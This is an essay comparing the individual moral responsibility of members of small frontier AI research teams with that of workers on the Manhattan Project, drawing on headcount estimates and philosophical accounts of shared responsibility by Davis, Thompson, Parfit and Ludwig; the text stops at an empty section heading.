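# Individual Responsibility in Small Frontier AI Teams and in Large Weapons Projects

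## The argument that small teams carry more responsibility

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, employed more than 500,000 people over five years, according to the US National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*. People often say that frontier AI, the development of the most capable AI models of the day, depends on a few hundred researchers. If so, each of them may be responsible for more of the result than a worker on the bomb was.

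Ellis Byers was a machinist at the Rock Island Arsenal when Army recruiters came looking for people with his trade to work on a project they said would end the war. In 1945 he moved his family to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. *All in the family* (Gibson, 2023) recounts that he later told his grandson somebody would bring him a blueprint, and he would make the part without knowing exactly what it was for. He knew that the work was important and had to do with a weapon, but not that the weapon was a bomb. After the war he left the laboratory for a while, shaken by the bombings of Japan, then thought about the relatives his family had lost and the further deaths the bomb might have prevented, and went back. This is a family story told in the laboratory's own magazine almost eighty years later, so some details may have shifted. Like Byers, most workers on the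 project did not know its aim, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight* on why they joined. James Forde, who cleaned test tubes in a laboratory at Columbia University, learned what he had been working on from a newspaper headline.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, could not plead such ignorance. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that he was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model gains most of its general ability from very large amounts of data. In his resignation statement he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied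 that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Coxon could weigh the danger and resign before the harm he feared had happened, whereas Byers did his weighing afterwards.

### Senses and conditions of responsibility

The word "responsible" has too many meanings for a direct comparison of Byers and Coxon. The philosopher Michael Davis (2010) separates nine senses of it in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, an article about engineers. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. Three ideas are enough for most of the comparison between Byers and Coxon.

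Causal contribution is what a person's act adds to bringing about an outcome, whether or not the person is to blame. For Porter and colleagues, the act need only be *a* cause, meaning a necessary element in some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. A part that Byers machined passes this test if the bomb worked with it and the same assembly would have failed without it. A pretraining experiment passes if a model's later abilities depended on it. The test identifies causes but does not rank them, so it cannot by itself show that one contributor is more responsible than another.

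Moral responsibility means being open to blame or praise for an outcome that has already occurred. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to make sure that something happens or does not happen. Davis observes that English speakers tend to mark the difference by tense, as in "she *was* responsible for the accident" and "she *is* responsible for the repairs." A person can have one kind without the other. For example, a safety officer who starts work the morning after an accident is not to blame for it but has a duty to prevent the next one.

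The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for blame that most accounts share: there must be a causal connection between the person and the outcome, the person must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and the person must have been free to act otherwise. A companion entry, *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, defines the knowledge condition broadly enough to include awareness of an act's moral significance as well as its consequences. Byers knew that he was helping to make a weapon, but he did not have all the knowledge this condition requires.

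Porter and colleagues add a requirement for holding someone to account, in the sense of resenting what they did or demanding an apology. The person must have fallen short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people generally owe one another. A surgeon whose patient dies during an operation may have contributed to the death, known the risk and operated freely, but she deserves no blame if the operation was justified and she did it well.

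Davis does not accept that these conditions are strictly necessary. People blame a bystander who could easily have saved a drowning child and did not, even though the child would still have died if the bystander had never existed. A careful driver who hits a cat that runs out between parked cars had no choice and no warning, but he still ought to stop and see what he can do. Davis therefore treats cause, competence, choice and knowledge as considerations. The more of them are present, the stronger the case for responsibility, and sometimes one is enough. Byers's ignorance would excuse him from blame for the bomb under the usual conditions, but on Davis's view he might still owe some response simply because his parts were in it. His unease after the war seems much like what the driver would feel.

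### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is hard to assign in large groups, even after its different senses are distinguished. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson thought that the two common responses, assigning responsibility by rank and assigning it to the collective, both distort the idea of moral responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official caused and how far she acted voluntarily, and then to examine her excuses one at a time.

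The standard example from computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six people massive overdoses, and three of them eventually died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the accidents to software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a badly designed interface, and poor follow-up on accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

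The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and colleagues define a problem of many hands more strictly, as a case in which it is reasonable to hold the group morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual member responsible. Thompson's problem is at least partly one of finding the responsible people, which a better investigation might do, but under the stricter definition there may be nobody to find. Suppose ten engineers each make a change that is harmless alone, and none of them could have foreseen how the changes would interact. The firm could have checked the combination but never assigned anyone to do it. In this case the firm is at fault, but each engineer has a good excuse.

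Researchers disagree about how often shortfalls in individual responsibility occur. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call claims of such shortfalls "too quick" and attribute them mainly to faulty method. In later work, they distinguish a responsibility void, an outcome for which no individual is responsible, from fragmented responsibility, in which people are responsible, but at least some of them for different features of the outcome. The bomb looks more like a case of fragmented responsibility, with some people responsible for its design and others for the choice of a city.

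Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, similarly advises describing the outcome narrowly when assigning responsibility in organisations. Nobody may count as the cause of all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but a particular manager plainly caused the failure to take the usual precautions at the well. He concedes that even after an investigator has apportioned all the blame that individuals deserve, the damage may be far larger than the sum of their faults. His remedy is to add more people with better-defined duties. An organisation should name particular people to monitor and correct its structure, so that next time everyone knows whose failure it was.

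Davis argues that having many hands in a project never by itself relieves an engineer of responsibility. An outside investigator may be unable to tell who was behind a committee's decision, but each member knows how she voted. People can also take responsibility without tracing their own part, as President Truman did when he said that the buck stopped with him. After the Therac-25 deaths, the manufacturer investigated the malfunction and issued a detailed account of it. Davis counts this as a way of taking responsibility that was possible before anyone knew who was at fault. He also rejects the idea that an employee answers only for her own department, because she took the job voluntarily and can give notice. A code of ethics that American electrical engineers adopted in 1912 told them to leave an enterprise as soon as practicable if they found it to be "of questionable character."

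The points about votes and resignations apply to AI researchers, as they do to anyone with a job. The point about codes carries over less easily because it depends on which obligations a profession has accepted, and Davis mentions programmers who call themselves artists rather than engineers. His reply also does more to establish a duty to investigate, explain and repair than to show how much blame anyone deserves. He says that blame is the part of responsibility that least interests engineers as engineers.

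His remark about division matters most for small teams. He writes that responsibility is "not like weight", which necessarily gets lighter for each person when more people carry it. When ten people split a bill for damages, each person's share shrinks, but the blame each deserves, or the obligation to explain one's own part, may not shrink with it.

### Dilution, diffusion and concentration

Davis rejects the claim that each person's responsibility shrinks as the number of contributors grows, which may be called dilution. The crudest version divides responsibility equally. Each of 500,000 people who worked on the atomic bomb would bear two millionths of the responsibility for it, while each of 500 people who worked on a frontier model would bear two thousandths, a thousand times as much.

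Psychologists have found in experiments that people tend to feel or act less responsible when others are involved, which is called diffusion. These feelings can be mistaken. A machinist might wrongly feel that the bomb had nothing to do with him, or feel more responsible for it than he was. Evidence of diffusion therefore cannot establish dilution, in which each person actually bears less responsibility, though people who feel less responsible may easily come to believe that they are.

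Concentration is the claim that each member bears more responsibility when contributors are few and hard to replace. It is more than dilution in reverse because it also depends on replaceability, which is how soon and how well someone else would do the work if this person did not. A person could reject the idea that responsibility is divided into shares and still believe in concentration, because a contributor whom nobody can replace has more power over what happens. But anyone who agrees with Davis that numbers alone do not reduce blame should be equally hesitant to say that small numbers alone increase it.

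### The argument, step by step

Put as strongly as possible, the case for concentration in frontier AI runs as follows.

1. Few people build frontier AI.
2. The fewer the contributors to an outcome, the larger the part that each of them plays in it.
3. These contributors have scarce know-how, much of it tacit (skill that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down), and this makes them hard to replace.
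4. Each of them changes the outcome a good deal.
5. They know what they are building, and they are free to leave.

Therefore each of them is more responsible for what frontier AI brings about than the machinist was for the bomb.

The claim that few people build frontier AI depends on who is counted. The count could include only the core team, who design the system itself, or the whole organisation, or also the supply chain, meaning everyone else whose work the project needs. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes machine learning as a long series of stages, from choosing data and defining the task to training, comparing and monitoring models, each involving different people. Once developers borrow software toolkits and ready-made models, the number of contributors may have no definite limit. So the claim has to be about the core team. Coxon's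 closest counterpart in 1945 would then be a physicist who worked on the bomb's design, and Byers's counterpart today might be a technician who keeps the computers running. Coxon and Byers therefore differ in both the size of their projects and their roles within them.

A person can also play a large part in an outcome without changing it. If two people push a stalled car that either could have moved alone, each does half the work, but neither makes a difference to whether the car moves. Difference-making is the gap between what happens if a person contributes and what would have happened otherwise. It depends on who else is available and willing, so the argument needs a step about replacement. Members of a big organisation can still have a large effect. Davis gives the example of an engineer who designs only the riveting for the wing of a Boeing 737 and affects far more people than one who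 designs a whole small plane in a company of her own.

The steps about numbers, know-how and effect concern how much a researcher contributes, but the argument also has to show how responsible she is. Thompson holds that causing an outcome is only a threshold for responsibility, and that the degree of responsibility depends on how far ignorance or compulsion limited the person's choice. If he is right, the comparison between Coxon and Byers depends almost entirely on the step about knowledge and freedom, and very little on the headcount. A defender of the full argument has to add the premise that blame grows with the size of the contribution once a person is over the threshold.

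The conclusion can also be about duties instead of blame. Someone with unusual power over a dangerous project may have an unusually strong duty to make it safer, or to stop working on it, long before anything has gone wrong. This version does not require that any harm has occurred, so it fits Coxon's situation better. The catastrophe he warned of has not happened, whereas the bombs that Byers helped to make fell on two cities.

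Both versions of the argument assume that building frontier AI is wrong in some way, either because it does harm or because it imposes a risk that nobody is entitled to impose. None of the five steps establishes this. If a small, irreplaceable team does nothing wrong, there is no blame to concentrate on its members, however much they know. The assumption is harder to establish for AI than for a bomb that has gone off. Van de Poel and Sand point out that people may be unable to learn of some risks before they occur, so it is uncertain how far anyone can be responsible for them. A researcher who imposes a risk she could have foreseen is easier to blame than one whose work turns out badly in a way that nobody could have predicted.

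The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. If few contributors, scarce skill and a large individual effect would concentrate blame for a disaster, they would also concentrate credit for a cure. Davis remarks that hardly anyone wants to deny engineers credit for their good works, though the arguments that would excuse them from blame would also deny them credit. The Byers family, which has worked at Los Alamos for four generations, told Gibson that they were proud of their contributions, including the machinist's, although an equal division would give him two millionths of the credit for the bomb.

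## How many people built the bomb, and how many build frontier AI

The argument for concentration begins with the claim that few people build frontier AI, a few hundred compared with the Manhattan Project's half a million. But the half million comes from personnel records and includes labourers who stayed for a few weeks, while the few hundred comes mostly from executives and recruiters guessing how many people in the world have a rare skill.

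### The bomb's half a million

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) took the figures in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* from a once-secret postwar report on the project's personnel. The project grew from little more than an idea on paper in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 workers in June 1944. By the end of 1946, its contractors had made about 610,000 hires, a total Wellerstein read off a graph, and more than 560,000 people had left their jobs.

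Turnover explains most of the gap between 125,310 and 610,000. Construction workers at Hanford, the site in Washington State that produced plutonium, left at an average rate of 20% a month. At that rate the average worker stays about five months, so keeping one job filled for two years takes five or six people. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, the monthly rate was 17% for construction workers and 6.6% for the staff who ran the plants. Construction workers at Hanford resigned three times as often as they were discharged. Of those who resigned, 26% cited their own illness, 13% poor working conditions and only 2% wages.

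Many of the 610,000 joined after the bombs had fallen on Japan, so Wellerstein estimated how many came before. He assumed that the project replaced about 17% of its workers every month, which roughly reproduces the total number of hires, and then subtracted everyone who joined after August 1945. That left around 485,000. A reader objected that turnover might have been lower during the war than after it. Wellerstein replied that turnover had varied a lot, reaching about 42% for construction at Oak Ridge in November 1945, and that he had settled for a smooth average. If the reader was right, the true figure is below 485,000. Wellerstein also allows that some people may have been hired twice. Half a million is therefore a fair estimate of the number of hires, but probably somewhat high as a count of people.

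Los Alamos, where Byers worked, had a couple of thousand people at most, so it hardly shows on the graph of monthly employment. The great majority of the project's workers were at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where they first built the plants and then ran them to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs.

The number of scientists among the half million is harder to determine. The figures that Wellerstein reproduces group people by site and by whether they were building plants or running them, so a physicist and a cook at Los Alamos fall into the same category. The laboratory's total is the closest figure to a count of the bomb's designers, but it includes Byers and the other machinists. It also leaves out the researchers at Columbia University and the staff of companies such as the Kellex Corporation in New York, which played an important part in the early construction work.

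### Where the "few hundred" comes from

In *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, a Euronews article of May 2026, Mealha makes the common claim that "perhaps only a few hundred people" can build frontier AI systems at scale, but gives no source for the number. Mealha also profiles five people, some of them valued for something other than research. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, is included largely because top researchers follow her when she moves.

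Other versions of the claim go back to Naveen Rao, who founded two AI companies and then became vice president of AI at the data company Databricks. An opinion piece in The Blaze quotes him saying that "only a couple hundred people in the world" have the expertise to train the most advanced models. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer asked whether fewer than 1,000 researchers could build a new frontier model, and Rao said yes. The two figures are compatible, but they aren't separate estimates because both rest on Rao's opinion.

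Rao was in a good position to know, because he was closely involved in recruiting top researchers for Databricks and competed for them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. An employer who has to pay researchers gains by playing down how rare they are, and Rao did the opposite, which counts slightly in favour of his answer. But scarcity also helped to justify the $1.3 billion sale of his last start-up and the enormous sums that companies pay for start-ups full of top researchers, which he defended in the interview. It also helped to justify the $10 billion that Databricks was raising at the time, nearly all of it to buy back shares from its employees.

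The widest range comes from a Reuters report that Gulf Times carried in May 2025. Eight sources estimated the number of elite AI researchers at between a few dozen and around a thousand. The top of that range is roughly thirty times the bottom, so the sources can hardly have meant the same group. According to the report, the estimates rest on a belief that a very small number of researchers have made outsized contributions to large language models, and so could determine whether a new model succeeds or fails.

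The argument treats the small number of builders and the large effect of each one as separate steps. But if someone must have changed the outcome to count as a builder, the claim about numbers already includes the claim about effect. Someone who counted only a cathedral's architects as its builders would also find that the builders were few and influential, however many masons had worked on it. A headcount can support the argument only if the criteria for inclusion don't depend on how much each person mattered.

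Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports the OpenAI chief executive's view that companies are betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to make the breakthroughs that lead to superintelligence. Altman also estimated that "many thousands of people" could make such discoveries. He was trying to hire and retain researchers, so it would have suited him if they believed there were plenty of others. The two estimates are still compatible, because the first is of how many people will make the discoveries, while the second bears on how easily others could have made them instead.

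These estimates all concern ability or achievement worldwide, and none counts the people who worked on a particular model. Rao's thousand may include a researcher who could train a frontier model but works on something else, and may leave out an engineer who kept a real training run going for months. Rao himself said that the people who scale a model up are "infrastructure talent" and not AI talent as such. Yet his best example of an extraordinary individual was a programmer of GPUs, the chips that AI models run on, who had moved from one of Rao's companies to OpenAI. According to Rao, every answer that a model produces there runs through this man's code, so any sensible count of OpenAI's core team would include him.

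The estimates may also be out of date. In a 2024 podcast from the investment firm a16z, Rao said that skill with language models was spreading to many businesses, though none had the same density of talent as the leading laboratories. He told The Verge that the infrastructure side of the talent pool was growing but top researchers were still very hard to find. Yet the figure Euronews gave in May 2026 is no higher than Rao's from 2024. The pool may have stayed the same size, but journalists seem just as likely to have been repeating the old number.

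Some companies list contributors in their reports on new models. These lists would be a better basis for counting a core team, because they name people who worked on one system. But the company decides whom to credit, and a long list may mix the people who designed the model with those who tested it or negotiated for the data.

### How large the companies are

Entire AI companies once had only a few hundred employees. In late 2023, Pasricha wrote in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown that year from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Those totals included all staff, including lawyers and office managers.

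The companies have since grown too large for the phrase to fit. In November 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked back on the company's growth from about 300 people to 950 and said that "talent density beats talent mass", according to Guo, Ao and colleagues in *Anthropic*. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's filing to sell shares to the public. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, the company was nearly eighteen times as large as it had been in late 2023.

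OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, attributes this to a Financial Times report based on two unnamed sources. The new staff were to work mainly in product development, engineering, research and sales. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) links the hiring to a push to sell to businesses. Much of the growth is therefore outside the core team, though some is in research.

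Google DeepMind, the third of the leading developers, is hard to compare with these two because it is a division of Google, which designs chips and runs its own data centres. Counting only the division's staff would leave out thousands of Google employees who do work that Anthropic has to buy from other firms, but a count of all Google employees would include everyone who works on maps and advertising.

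The same difficulty affects the comparison with the bomb, on a much larger scale. At its peak the Manhattan Project had about 24 times as many people as Anthropic has now, but those 125,310 people worked for contractors, and most of them built or ran factories. The people who do the equivalent work for AI, building data centres and making chips, work for other companies. If the Army had been able to buy uranium and plutonium from a supplier, as an AI company buys computing power, the organisation behind the bomb might have been little more than Los Alamos and a head office. Anthropic, with 5,300 people, would be more than twice as large.

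Much of the contrast between a vast weapons project and a small AI company comes from how the work is organised. The Army had to create an industry, and the project's records included everyone who worked in it, whereas AI companies draw on industries that already existed.

### The work that AI companies buy

Spending gives some idea of how much of the labour behind frontier AI is done outside the AI companies. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on its own personnel, according to EconoTimes. For every dollar it spent on staff, it spent nearly three on machines and the people who make, house and power them. At that rate, computing and infrastructure would cost it about $18 billion a year. The entire Manhattan Project cost around $2 billion at the time, which Wellerstein converts to roughly $30 billion in 2012 money.

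Anthropic's spending gives only a rough estimate of how many people work to supply it. If every $300,000 paid for one person's work for a year, the spending would support about 60,000 people outside the company. The real number could easily be several times lower, because much of the money becomes profit for the suppliers. Some of the spending also goes to running models for customers rather than creating them. Even so, Anthropic probably depends on the work of tens of thousands of people, and it is only one of several such companies.

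These workers include the builders of data centres, and Semafor notes that the boom is creating blue-collar construction jobs. They also include data annotators, or labellers, who mark up examples or judge a model's answers so that developers can train and test it. Mealha describes Scale AI, one of the main labelling firms, as a supplier to governments, ordinary businesses and the leading AI laboratories. A labeller at such a firm might contribute to several rival models in the same month, so adding up each company's supply chain would count many people more than once. It would also be hard to know where to stop counting, because a worker in a chip factory may not know whether a given batch will end up in a data centre or a games console.

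The bomb also depended on a supply chain. Dan Downing, one of Wellerstein's readers, compared counting only the project's employees to counting only an army's combat troops and leaving out the clerks, munitions workers and merchant sailors. He suggested that, with suppliers, transporters and housekeepers included, one could make a case that 10% of the American workforce was helping to make the bomb at the start of 1945. The labour force was about 55 million, so that would be more than five million people.

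Downing's principle is sound, but his number looks much too high. Wellerstein estimates that the bomb accounted for a little under 1% of US spending on the Second World War. Even if every worker in the country had contributed to the war effort, 1% of them would be about 550,000. A few hundred thousand is a more believable figure for the number of people whose labour went into the bomb at any one time, inside and outside the project. This assumes that a dollar spent on the bomb bought about as much labour as a dollar spent on tanks or ships.

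### Comparing like with like

The table compares the two efforts. Its supply chain figures are rough estimates based on spending, and its figures for the two core teams are only slightly more reliable.

| Circle | First atomic bombs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core team: those who design the central thing | Wellerstein: a couple of thousand at most at Los Alamos, support staff included | Gulf Times: a few dozen to around 1,000 across all companies. Rao in The Verge: under 1,000 |
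| Organisation: all who work alongside them | Wellerstein: 125,310 at the peak, about 485,000 hires up to August 1945 | EconoTimes: about 5,300 at Anthropic. Tetley: about 4,500 at OpenAI in March 2026, with a plan for 8,000 |
| Supply chain: everyone whose work it needs | Perhaps a few hundred thousand at a time, the project's own employees included | Probably tens of thousands for Anthropic alone |

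The popular ratio of one to a thousand compares the core team in AI with the whole organisation behind the bomb, which are diagonally opposite in this table. Comparing 500 AI researchers with the couple of thousand at Los Alamos gives a ratio of one to four, and using Rao's upper limit of 1,000 gives one to two.

Even these smaller ratios probably exaggerate the difference, because the Los Alamos figure includes everyone at the laboratory, while the AI figure includes only people whom somebody regards as exceptional. A fair comparison would count the people who could have designed an atomic bomb in 1944, or those at Los Alamos who made outsized contributions to it. That number might well be in the dozens or low hundreds, about the same as the lower estimates for AI.

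A count at one moment also excludes people who have already left. Wellerstein warns that peak employment is a misleading answer to how many people it took to make the bomb, because so many others had come and gone. The estimates of a few hundred people in AI likewise cover only those available at the time. Several of the people Mealha profiles helped build OpenAI and then left, and the models OpenAI trains today are still based partly on their work. A cumulative count of everyone who has ever been in the core of the field would be higher than any of the estimates, and it rises every year.

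The argument for concentration is stronger if researchers are counted by company. Los Alamos was a single laboratory with a single goal, whereas the thousand or so AI researchers are spread over several competing companies. If they were divided evenly among the seven that Rao named, each would have about 140, far fewer than the couple of thousand at Los Alamos. A defender of the argument could say that a researcher at Anthropic shares her responsibility with about 140 colleagues and has nothing to do with what happens at Google.

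Whether that is right depends partly on how separate the companies are. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem in which a small group of leading researchers keep moving between laboratories. They take what they have learned with them, so a method developed at one company may turn up in another's models. The choice between counting one company and counting the whole field also affects what the researchers are responsible for. A team of 140 can be the team behind one company's model, but people across the whole field contribute to the arrival of superintelligence, or to the race towards it that Coxon described. An argument about responsibility for those larger outcomes therefore has to count all of these people, not just one company's team.

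The diagonal comparison compares a researcher who is one of a few hundred people with a machinist who was one of half a million. That is perhaps fair, because the argument's conclusion is about a machinist, but it would show nothing new about AI if the researcher is more responsible than Byers because she is a designer and he made parts. The same difference existed within one laboratory in 1945. A physicist who worked out how to set off the plutonium bomb also belonged to a small group, and she too had a larger part in the result than Byers did.

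A fair version of the first step therefore compares only the core designers of each project. One can reasonably claim that the group designing frontier AI is about the same size as the group that designed the bomb, or a few times smaller. But even if responsibility divides equally, that difference is far too small to make a contributor to AI a thousand times as responsible as a contributor to the bomb.

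### Today's machinist

The technician who keeps the computers running today is closer to the operators at Oak Ridge than to Byers. Like them, she runs equipment whose output other people turn into the final product, in her case a model rather than a bomb. An electrician who wires a data centre in Texas is doing the same kind of work as the builders of Hanford.

Byers made parts of the bomb itself from other people's blueprints. The most similar job in AI is data labelling. Labellers follow written instructions to produce examples or ratings used to train a model, and they may never learn which model it was or what it can do. But Byers had a skilled trade and lived at Los Alamos among the bomb's designers, while labellers often work for an outside firm and may never meet anyone from the company that trains the model. In that respect, a junior programmer at an AI company who writes a small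 tool to someone else's specification is more like him.

None of these people is among the few hundred. A labeller or a data-centre electrician could argue as readily as Byers could, and for much the same reasons, that their share in the result was small.

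## Whether responsibility divides by the number of contributors

The second step of the argument for concentration is that the fewer people contribute to an outcome, the larger the part each of them plays. A labeller who says her share was tiny relies on this step, as does a critic who says a researcher's share is large. The simplest precise version divides responsibility by headcount, so that each of N contributors is responsible for 1/N of what they produce together. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) called this the share-of-the-total view and listed it first among five mistakes in "moral mathematics".

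### Parfit's miners

Rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to weigh it down. Three people are on their way to the platform. Anna could join them, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. A fifth person is ready to take her place on the platform.

On the share-of-the-total view, Anna saves 25 people by joining the three others on the platform, a quarter of the hundred. If the fifth person comes too, her share falls to 20. In both cases, she seems to do more good by joining than by saving ten people elsewhere. But when the fifth person comes, 100 people live if Anna joins and 110 live if she goes elsewhere, so following the view would let ten people die unnecessarily.

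Parfit tried to repair the view that each rescuer is credited with an equal share of the lives saved before rejecting it. If Anna is the fifth person on the platform, her arrival cuts the shares of the other four from 25 to 20, which reduces their combined share by 20. Subtracting that from her own 20 leaves zero, which is right because the other four would have saved the hundred miners without her. But suppose there is no fifth person and Anna could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share on the platform is 25 and she takes nothing from anyone else's, so even the repaired view implies that she should save the fifty, although the hundred miners would then drown.

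A second repair credits her with her own share plus whatever she adds to the others' shares. Without her the other three would save nobody, and with her they save 25 each, so she is credited with 25 plus 75, or 100. That is right too, but by the same reasoning each of the other three also saves 100. The four contributions then add up to 400 lives, so they cannot be shares of the 100 that the rescue saved.

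The second repair amounts to a test of difference-making, since it compares what happens if Anna joins with what happens if she doesn't. She makes a difference of 100 lives if nobody can take her place and none if somebody can. Four people stand on the platform in both cases, so the headcount alone doesn't determine how much difference she makes.

These cases are about what to do, so someone could accept what they show and still divide the credit equally afterwards, as four rescuers might split a reward. But an equal division would not show how much had depended on each person, so it cannot support the next step in the argument for concentration, which is that each researcher changes the outcome a good deal.

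### When nobody makes a difference

Judging people only by the difference they make also has an awkward consequence. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether he died, so on this view neither did anything wrong.

Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm alone. The people responsible are the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently. The two gunmen are such a group. The harm would also not have happened if the gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is excluded because the group doesn't need him to meet the condition.

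The rule works less well when a group has more people than it needs. If five rescuers stand on a platform that needs four, any two of them could have stopped the lift by stepping off, so there are ten smallest groups that could have stopped it instead of one. Parfit noticed this problem but deferred it. The problem is much worse for a large project. If 300 people work on a model that 250 could have finished, any 51 of them could have stopped it by leaving together, and the number of different groups of 51 is enormous.

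Four years later Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, he wrote that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what people do together. He held that the two gunmen together did something objectively wrong, or wrong given all the facts, but he now denied that this made each gunman's act objectively wrong. Blame is a separate question that depends on what each gunman had reason to believe and what he was trying to do. A gunman who didn't know about the other was attempting murder, and Parfit saw no injustice in punishing him as a murderer. If the two had agreed to shoot, each did wrong when he agreed, because he made it likely that the other would fire.

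The draft is rough, and one section is only an outline, so it is better evidence that Parfit had lost confidence in his old answer than that the new one works. In its hardest case, which is also the one most like a large project, nobody has conspired and each person is certain that the others will carry on. Parfit says only that blame in this case may depend on people's motives. Still, on his later view, anyone who blames a researcher for harm done by her group has to find the fault in what she herself did, expected or intended, and not merely in her membership.

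Parfit did not retract his argument about small effects. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand wounded men in the desert. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, but together the men receive a whole pint from each contributor. In the 1988 draft, Parfit holds that a contributor does as much good as if she had carried her pint to one man, and he reasons in the same way about small harms to many people. If the cart is already full, however, her pint only makes it overflow, and she has no reason to pour it in.

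The same applies to small chances of harm. Parfit thinks a nuclear engineer could not reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, which amounts to one expected death. By that arithmetic, a researcher who added a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a catastrophe that killed eight billion people would add 80 expected deaths.

A contribution isn't negligible just because many people contributed, if it affects an equally large number of people. A machinist on a weapons project or a data labeller on an AI project has a better excuse if the project would have reached the same result without her.

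### Blame that does not divide

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that several people can be responsible for the same death, and that one of them is no less responsible just because the others are too. He thought talk of sharing responsibility misleads people into imagining a pie of fixed size, with thinner slices when more people share it. In his 1988 draft, Parfit also rejected a "fixed quantity of blame" and wrote that two murderers do not each deserve only half the blame of one. He added in a note that he did not believe anyone really deserves anything, so his claim is about how blame would work if people did deserve it.

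The philosopher Kirk Ludwig makes the most detailed recent case against division in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019). In his example, ten men beat a victim to death with equal blows, and it takes all ten to kill him. If responsibility were proportional to causal contribution, each man would be responsible for only a tenth of the death, and no one would be responsible for all of it, even though every man intended it. The men could also reduce their guilt by recruiting others, and in a gang of a million, no one would bear significant blame. Ludwig finds this absurd because two people who each want a man dead don't become less guilty by acting together.

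Ludwig explains the result by what each man intends. A lone killer intends that his victim die. A member of the gang intends this too, and differs only in that his plan includes other men's blows. He cannot carry out the plan alone, but neither can a lone gunman, who depends on the gun working and on nobody stepping in front of the victim. Ludwig argues that, from each attacker's point of view, the other men's blows are likewise part of the world he relies on. Each is therefore as much to blame as if he had killed the man by himself, even if his own blows were weak, and even if nine men would have been enough.

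Ludwig extends the argument to unintended harm, which matters here because members of an AI company don't intend a catastrophe. In another example, ten men are filling an aquarium tank with buckets of water and will get a bonus if they finish by noon. They see that a toddler has fallen in, and they keep pouring. None of them wants the child to drown, but Ludwig holds each of them fully responsible when he does. Ludwig says the same of ten strangers who each earn a dollar a bucket and have no common plan, provided that each can see that the water will drown the child.

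He makes an exception when people are not acting together and the total harm is only the sum of what each does separately. If twenty bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car, each is responsible for $1,000 and not for $20,000. The death of the toddler cannot be divided this way, and neither can the deaths at Hiroshima, since nobody could match a particular victim to a particular machinist. The same would presumably be true of a catastrophe caused by an AI model. The exception also does not apply when people work together. If ten thieves jointly steal $100 million from a mint, each is responsible for the whole theft, even though money divides easily. Twenty engineers at unconnected firms who each released a faulty feature would therefore be responsible only for the harm to their own users, but if they had built the features together and foreseen the harm, each would be responsible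 for all of it.

If Ludwig is right, both the second step and the machinist's plea fail. A researcher doesn't become more responsible by working in a small team, because she would have been fully responsible in a large one. A machinist who foresaw what the bomb would do would also be fully responsible, whether he had three colleagues or half a million. Byers's excuse would be that he did not know he was making a bomb, and the size of the project would not strengthen that excuse.

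Ludwig's argument is hard to accept in full because it implies that a cook at Los Alamos who had guessed the laboratory's purpose would be as responsible for the deaths as the physicist who designed the bomb's trigger. Ludwig says that, for lack of space, he leaves out authority, hierarchy and the delegation of tasks, which are most of what distinguishes a project from a gang. His argument is strongest for people who are doing the same thing for the same reason. A more modest claim, closer to Zimmerman's, avoids this objection by holding only that other people's involvement doesn't by itself reduce anyone's responsibility. On this view, the cook may still be less responsible than the physicist because of what she herself did and controlled.

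### How close each person came to being decisive

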